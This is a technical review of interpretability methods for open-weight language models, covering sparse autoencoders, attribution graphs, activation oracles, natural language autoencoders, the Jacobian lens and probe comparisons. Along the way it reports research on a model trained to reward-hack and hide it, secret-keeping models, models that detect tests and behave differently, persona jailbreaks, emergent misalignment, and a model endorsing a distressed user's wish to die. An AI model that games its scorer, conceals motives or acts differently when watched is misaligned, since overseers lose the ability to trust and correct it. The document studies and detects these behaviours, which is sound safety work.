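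Findings about the text of the distilled models' reasoning are the most likely to carry over to R1. These models learned from R1's chains of thought, so the importance of planning and doubt should reflect how R1 writes. Goodfire's SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter R1 also contain features for backtracking. Findings about directions, features and heads are less likely to carry over because R1 has different weights, and some differ even between two distilled models. Bogdan and colleagues found that receiver heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B concentrated more on key sentences than those in its base model, giving the top sentences up to 1.8 times as much attention. They found no such difference in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

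A next step that needs little compute would be to repeat Ward and colleagues' experiment on Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B and its Qwen2.5 base. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, steering should make the Qwen2.5 base backtrack, although it did not make base Llama do so. DeepSeek has published R1's base model, so the hybrid test could be run on that pair too, but it would mean running two 671-billion-parameter models side by side.

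## Which methods other than sparse autoencoders work on open-weight models?

An SAE does not show how a model gets from one activation to the next, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Researchers have developed other methods to fill these gaps. All of them need the model's weights, and several need text similar to the developer's training data, but none needs that data itself.

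| Method | What the researcher gets | Text needed besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | The features that lead from a prompt to the next token | A large general collection to train transcoders, or none if someone has published them |
| Tracing an algorithm by hand | The steps of one computation, such as addition | Short prompts the researcher writes |
| Assistant Axis | How far the model has moved from its usual character | Mainly role-play answers that the model writes itself |
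| Activation oracles | Answers to questions about an activation | Labelled examples, web pages and chats |
| Natural language autoencoders | A written description of an activation | General text like that used for pretraining |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words for an activation | About 1,000 passages of such text |

### Drawing a path from input to output

MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing a computation. As Dunefsky and Chlenski explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. A researcher can replace every MLP with a transcoder and follow its few active features instead of the neurons.

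The researcher also runs the original model on the prompt and keeps its attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the earlier ones. With these fixed, only multiplication and addition remain between one feature and the next. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is then

A = a × w

Here, a is the strength of s on this prompt and w is the weight of the connection. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for w, which combines the direction that s writes, the fixed computation in between and the direction that t reads. If s has strength 3 and w is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to t's input. The attribution graph shows all these contributions as arrows, from the prompt tokens through the active features to the candidate next tokens. The researcher then drops the weak arrows and groups similar features under one label.

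Anthropic developed the method for its own models. Michael Hanna and colleagues made it available for open-weight models in circuit-tracer, a free tool that *Circuit-Diff* (2026) lists under the MIT licence. In one demonstration, the researcher asks Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researcher turns these features down and turns up features for California, the model answers "Sacramento". This is causal evidence that the model works out the state as a step towards naming the capital.

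The tool has ready-made transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Many studies use models smaller than the largest of these. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used Gemma 3 4B and trained its own transcoders for it, and *CodeCircuit* (2026) used Gemma 2 2B.

The graphs leave out part of the computation in three ways:

- Transcoders copy the MLPs imperfectly. The graph includes the difference as "error" nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, so nothing explains where their content comes from.
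- The attention patterns are fixed, so the graph cannot explain why the model looked at one word and not another.
- Large graphs need trimming. *CodeCircuit* kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

Circuit-tracer calculates what share of the influence on the answer passes through features rather than errors. The share varies with the prompt and the transcoders, so no single figure applies to a model. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

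Older methods that trace whole attention heads and MLPs explain less. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) applied one to questions whose answers depend on the date. It identified the layer 14 MLP of Gemma 2 2B as important but could not show which features made it important. It also found three attention heads in Gemma that specialise in such questions and none in Qwen3 4B or Llama 3.2 1B, so a circuit found in one model may not exist in another.

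Reading the graphs takes a lot of human work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model for the grouping and labelling, but tested this on only 15 reference graphs for one model.

### How does Llama add 37 and 48?

Researchers can also study one simple task in detail without training a dictionary. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest, got 98.0 per cent right, and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, got 80.5 per cent.

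They found that a model's activation at a number a follows a regular pattern:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the matrix C to the activations. The formula combines a straight line, on which larger numbers lie further along, with four circles. On the circle for T = 10, each increase of 1 is a tenth of a turn, so 7, 17 and 27 all land on the same point. They call the shape a helix.

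To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on each dial. For 37 + 48:

| Dial | Angle of 37 | Angle of 48 | Sum | What the sum means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| T = 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | It is 85 or 185 |

The straight line gives 37 + 48 = 85 and rules out 185. The line alone would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but the model's activations are too noisy. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's activations for numbers and used it to add. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent.

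They changed activations to test whether the models use the helix. In a sum such as 12 + 48, they replaced the activation at "12" with the helix formula's value for 37 and measured how much the score of "85" rose. In GPT-J, the formula raised the score of the new sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation from that sum and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

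"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and later MLPs turn it into a score for each possible number. The researchers could not isolate the step in which the MLPs add the numbers by combining the two angles.

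The path from the two numbers to the answer is established for GPT-J but only partly for Llama. The replacement test worked for the first number in Llama, so Llama uses a helix to represent it. The helix for the answer explained less of what happens at the last token in Llama than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs have a more complicated design, but they did not investigate further.

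The study needed only the weights, simple arithmetic prompts and about two days on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The method is much harder to apply to other tasks, because someone has to guess the right formula each time.

### A direction for the assistant's character

An instruct model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but users can get it to take on other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that measures how far each model has moved from its usual character.

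They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five versions of its instructions and 240 questions, which makes 1,200 answers. They discarded answers that did not take on the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for answers in the model's normal character and calculated

v = (average activation in normal answers) − (average activation across fully played roles)

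This direction is the Assistant Axis. To check that it was not just a product of their definition, Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the roles' activations vary most. In all three models, this second direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and consultants, with the normal assistant near the evaluator and consultant end. Its cosine similarity with v was more than 0.71 at the middle layer.

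Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour. Told to act as an economist, Qwen3 32B answered "Where did you come from?" by naming Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character. Without steering, those jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

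Constant steering can damage ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues developed a version that acts only when the model has drifted:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, h·v is the activation's position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, an activation at position 4 gives min(−6, 0) = −6, so the formula adds 6v and moves it up to 10. An activation at 13 gives min(3, 0) = 0 and stays the same. Lu and colleagues applied the limit at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

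This reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. If the same reduction applied to the success rates above, about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work. The 60 per cent figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit based on results from these same tests.

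The models also drifted without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing, and moved away when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the limit in place it recognised the signs of distress. Language models played the users, so the rate of drift with real people may differ. A model that plays an angel is about as far from the assistant as one that plays a demon, and the distance predicted harmful answers only moderately, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

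Lu and colleagues didn't need any of the models' training text. They used a public set of chats to scale the steering, and the models generated the rest of the text. They did not test reasoning or mixture-of-experts models, which now include most of the largest open-weight releases.

### Asking questions about an activation

A direction like the Assistant Axis measures one property of a model's activations, while an activation oracle can be asked any question about them. The oracle is a second language model that takes the activations as input and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained and released oracles for Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also trained one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

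Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers work equally well. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

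- questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone it should use
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- passages of web text and chat, where the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations

The third kind needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training took 90 hours on one Nvidia H200 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 hours on an older H100 for Qwen3 8B.

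The oracle could answer most questions by recovering the text from the activations, so a good test needs information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. It named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses activations. On Llama 3.3 70B, the oracle had to find a hidden instruction that the model was following, and it scored 59 per cent against 52.

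These results show that the oracles can read some information that is only in a model's weights, though they miss the word four times out of five. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that uses only the model's text did better than the oracle. In another test, the models had learned facts about invented people, and the oracle was given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for the open-weight models gave the right fact about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies of the models.

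Oracles also answer when they lack the information, because they are not trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that they are hard to evaluate on ordinary text, since an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Activation oracles can only learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without such answers. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training minimises the average of

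‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is the same as in an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features.

The verbaliser writes nonsense if both models start as plain copies of the model under study, so the Anthropic team first trained them on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use. All the text was general material similar to pretraining data.

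Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers NLAs for layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and layer 41 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and anyone can download the training code. Running the model, verbaliser and reconstructor together takes a lot of memory. The verbaliser is as large as the model, and the reconstructor contains the model's layers up to the one under study, so for Llama the three have about 187 billion parameters, or roughly 370 GB at 2 bytes each.

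Fraser-Taliente and colleagues carried out their main checks on Claude. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, and Claude went on to use "rabbit" as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt the activation from each version and steered Claude with the difference. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured information that Claude used to choose the rhyme.

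The test most relevant to models released only as weights used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. An AI agent with an NLA could find this motive without access to the training data, even though the NLA's own training text did not mention it. An SAE trained on the same general text did not help. However, the NLA started from the weights of the model under investigation, so it may have inherited knowledge of the motive from them.

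The descriptions also contain false details. A description of a text on Korean history might name a chronicle the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

Training does not prevent such errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a study of a public NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, points out that the reconstructor only needs enough information to rebuild the activation. If two versions of a detail lead to the same reconstruction, the score is the same whichever one the verbaliser writes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that descriptions matched their own activation better than descriptions of other activations did in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one to four false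 claims, the true one matched better only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A good reconstruction score is therefore little evidence that any particular sentence is true.

More training may not help methods that describe activations in natural language. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that more training made descriptions for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all their auditing tests rose early in training, but some later fell. Chen proposes rewarding descriptions for the range of activations they fit instead of a single one, which kept the gains and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

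### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which Wendler and colleagues used on Llama 2, assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer, so it often produces nonsense in early layers. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the difference. For each layer it uses a matrix

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer)

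Each entry of J measures how much a small change in one number of the activation changes one number at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. J averages these effects over 1,000 passages of text similar to pretraining data. To read an activation h, the researcher multiplies it by J and converts the result into word scores as the model does at its final layer. If multiplying by J left h unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens.

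The average separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text. Suppose a direction raises the score of "tax" by 0.4 in each of four passages. It raises the score of "seven" by 2 in one passage and lowers it by 0.7 in the other three. The averages are 0.4 for "tax" and about −0.03 for "seven", so only "tax" appears near the top of the list.

The lens needs no training and little storage. For Llama 3.3 70B, J would have about 67 million entries per layer (8,192 × 8,192), a sixteenth the size of Goodfire's SAE for one layer of that model. But the lens can only identify concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

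In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model wrote the numbers, the lens listed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test such readings, the researchers removed the part of the activations that the lens can read. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed only these words, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before.

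These causal checks used Claude models. For open-weight models, Neuronpedia hosts lens readings, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. Anyone with the weights and 1,000 ordinary passages can compute J and repeat the removal tests. The choice of passages probably matters more to outsiders than to Anthropic, which can use text similar to its models' training data. The results held up when Anthropic varied the number of passages, but that does not show how the lens would change with passages unlike the training data.

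## How reliable are the features, and do they beat simpler methods?

An SAE takes hundreds of millions of activations or more to train, while a linear probe needs a few hundred labelled examples and a prompt needs none. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with these simpler methods, and the SAEs usually lost. Other researchers replied that the comparisons had used the wrong features or the wrong tasks. Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

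### Steering with a feature or with a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for steering models towards a concept and for detecting concepts in text. It covers two layers each of the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

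S = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero scores 0. In the detection test, each method scores texts with and without the concept. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
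|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | Not tested | 0.914 |

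The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most one in six SAE-steered answers passed all three criteria. By similar reasoning, at least 45 per cent of prompted answers did.

Poor labels explain much of the SAEs' weak detection. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples per concept to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered even worse than the SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept may not be useful for steering. The detection test is also fairly easy. Counting words scored 0.914, which suggests that vocabulary alone was enough to detect most concepts.

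### Choosing features that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used many features that could not have worked, because a feature can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. In their example, a Gemma 2 feature at layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Turning it up did nothing at moderate strengths, and at high strengths the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 that raises the scores of words like "hair" worked as intended, and the model gave a girl in its story messy hair.

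Arad and colleagues developed a test to find the second kind of feature. They convert the feature's direction into token scores, as the logit lens does, and keep the 20 highest tokens. They then turn the feature up while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the token from this list that the model now ranks highest:

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), where P = (1 − r/V) · p

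Here r is the token's rank, V is the vocabulary size and p is the token's probability. If steering makes " hair" the most likely next token with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. The test needs one short run of the model per feature and no labelled examples.

On AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers, and prompting scored about 1.07 at both.

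Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain by comparing their filtered features with AxBench's SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their unfiltered features already scored much higher than AxBench's, so part of the gain comes from something else in their set-up. The filter alone improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. It also appears to remove the concepts whose features fail the test, in which case the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the prompting average.

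Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched Gemma Scope features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by checking which feature was active on posts with each tag. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though it stayed below prompting. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the better labels.

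This result shows that some features steer well, but it does not cover what AxBench tests. AxBench starts from a list of concepts and tests whether a method can produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start from the features and keep the concepts that fit them best. A user who wants a particular concept may find that no feature matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and see its main value in research, because a successful intervention confirms that a label is right.

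*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to select them. Features with directions similar to a linear probe's steered the model about equally well, even when their statistical scores differed. One reason may be feature splitting, where a concept is spread across several features and selecting by score may find only some of them.

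### 113 probing tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and they replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two answers. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods trained directly on the activations, including a linear probe. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary method on the test data would favour whichever side had more variants to try. They therefore chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, as a researcher who hadn't seen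 the test data would have to. They did this first with only the ordinary methods and then with the SAE probes included, and compared the test scores.

With plenty of balanced training data, the validation step picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, where using only a few meaningful features might keep a probe from learning chance patterns in the data. But SAE probes gave no consistent advantage with as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

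A feature's label can be misleading even when it seems accurate. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature responded to the English words and not the French ones.

The strength of the baselines mattered a lot. SAE probes that read only the last token won on 2.2 per cent of the tasks. When they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6 per cent of a 60-task subset. That share fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes had a comparable way to read the whole text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong baseline.

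Given these results, a linear probe would probably match the toxicity detector in Qwen-Scope. More generally, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activation it came from, so a probe on the activation has more information to use.

### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B Instruct to recognise prompts with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that only asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request.

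The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chats closed about half the gap.

The team said in the same post that it was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but Smith and colleagues say the probing result alone would not have justified the change. Other negative results also influenced them, as did the small number of known tasks where SAEs beat a good baseline.

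Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give better probes, because harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a method worth the effort should help with tasks people care about, and that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

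Marks's objection is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of how complete a dictionary is. For detecting harmful requests today, though, the linear probe is still the better choice, since it takes less compute and is nearly perfect. He thinks a fairer test would have a person read the features and discard the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person. This raised the AUROC of two of their probes by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost on unfamiliar data.

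### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these failures with the successes. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts than for steering or detecting known ones, for which many good methods exist. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can use an SAE to get a long list of candidate concepts to check against the data.

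While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before training the probes, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score.

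Simpler methods can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that the ChatGPT texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. The advantage of SAEs for discovery is therefore partly convenience, since the features and labels already exist on sites like Neuronpedia. An SAE can also separate several causes that a single probe would mix into one direction.

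### Two training runs, two dictionaries

If SAEs are meant to list a model's concepts, it matters whether a second training run would give the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only the random initialization.

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so feature 500 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the two SAEs' features one-to-one and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the directions that detect the features and once with the directions that rebuild the activation. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

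Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent of them. About 92,000 features in each SAE had no close match in the other. In Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42 per cent. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, and on average about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

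Shared features had better explanations on average, but many unmatched ones also had good explanations, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses concepts that another run would have found. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap between runs, and longer training increased it. SAEs with a penalty on feature strengths shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs did.

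Llama Scope's large dictionaries are about as large as those for Llama 3 8B and were trained with TopK, so a second run would probably have produced many different features. The random starting numbers can also affect comparisons between layers. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same ones, which may make features in neighbouring layers look more alike than they would if each SAE had started from different numbers.

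Dictionaries that score well on other measures can still contain different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that two dictionaries can behave alike without sharing the same features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not the list of features the model "truly" uses. A researcher who needs one specific feature can still check it by steering, which doesn't require the feature to be unique.

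### Why a feature for L may miss "lion"

Feature absorption is another reason not to take labels at face value. Suppose a model represents both that a word starts with L and that the word is "lion". An ideal SAE would use two features on the token "lion", one general and one specific. But SAE training rewards using few features, and the SAE can get an equally good reconstruction with one by adding the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" feature and leaving the general feature off.

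The general feature then responds to "lamp", "letter" and "long" but not to "lion", and its label doesn't show this exception. A detector that relies on the feature would miss "lion", and turning the feature down to remove information about the first letter would leave that information in place for "lion". Such exceptions could matter more in a feature for, say, deception, where a researcher can't list all the cases in advance.

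*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in Gemma Scope using first-letter features, because a word's first letter is always known. It found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so a larger dictionary can make general features less reliable while adding specific ones. Smith and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, as a substantial improvement on this problem.

Absorption is probably not the main reason training runs learn different features. Allowing more active features reduces absorption, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiments it also reduced the overlap between runs.

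### What the reconstruction leaves out

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives evidence that some of an SAE's reconstruction error does not come from concepts its dictionary was too small to include, so a larger dictionary may not remove all of it.

The method splits the SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. Missing features should mostly end up in the predictable part, because a linear function can read each feature's strength from its direction. The researchers split the error of a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 features this way and trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well and learned less interpretable features than the one trained on the predictable part. The unpredictable part therefore seems to contain fewer concepts that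 a larger dictionary could capture. Some of it may come from the original SAE's mistakes in estimating feature strengths, or from structure that does not consist of separate directions.

The missing information can matter for practical tasks. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On familiar prompts, these probes did almost as well as probes trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar ones their AUROC was 0.048 lower. The reconstruction had lost some of the information the original probes used to recognise new jailbreaks.

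Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. Llama Scope's residual-stream dictionaries explain a similar share. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, so the percentages do not carry over to Llama, but the result shows that an SAE can reach this level of reconstruction with mostly wrong features.

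### Do the results hold at 70 billion parameters?

The AxBench, probing and seed studies above tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues would have needed feature labels to test a larger model, and no public list of labels existed for Gemma Scope's 27B dictionaries at the time.

Some evidence from Llama 3.3 70B mostly agrees with the results from smaller models. Smith and colleagues cite a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. The test probably used Llama 3.3 70B, since Apollo built its deception probes for that model. He, Xiong and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt improved the model's mathematics more than steering with SAE features did. When Jiang and colleagues compared chatbots' answers, Goodfire's SAE did better than a language model at discovery. These results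 support the distinction Peng and colleagues draw, on a model that people use in practice.

Prompting may have a larger lead over SAEs on bigger models. In AxBench, its average score rose from 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE score stayed at about 0.17. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the SAEs for the two models also differ.

It is harder to predict how much the features in Goodfire's SAE for the 70B model depend on the random seed. SAEs trained from different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features in Llama 3 8B than in Pythia 160M, but the Llama 3 8B dictionaries were also four times as large. Goodfire's dictionary has only half as many features as the Llama 3 8B dictionaries. Testing seed dependence directly would require training a second SAE on the same activations from a different random seed. Repeating AxBench on the 70B model would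 take less work, because Neuronpedia now has labels for most of Goodfire's 70B features.

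## What do weights alone allow a researcher to establish?

A model's output depends only on its weights, its input and random token sampling. Two models with the same weights would behave identically in every experiment, even if they were trained differently. So when a researcher changes an activation and the output changes, the result holds for the finished model, however it was trained.

### Finding and testing "persona" features

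Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can also make it give malicious answers on unrelated topics. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared GPT-4o's SAE features before and after such training and found several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona.

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice. For each model, they averaged the activations just before the response, with and without the fine-tuning, and looked for the SAE features whose directions best matched the difference. In Llama these included a feature for jailbreak prompts that ask the model to act evil, and in Qwen a feature for sarcasm. Switching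 off ten such features at one layer made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them.

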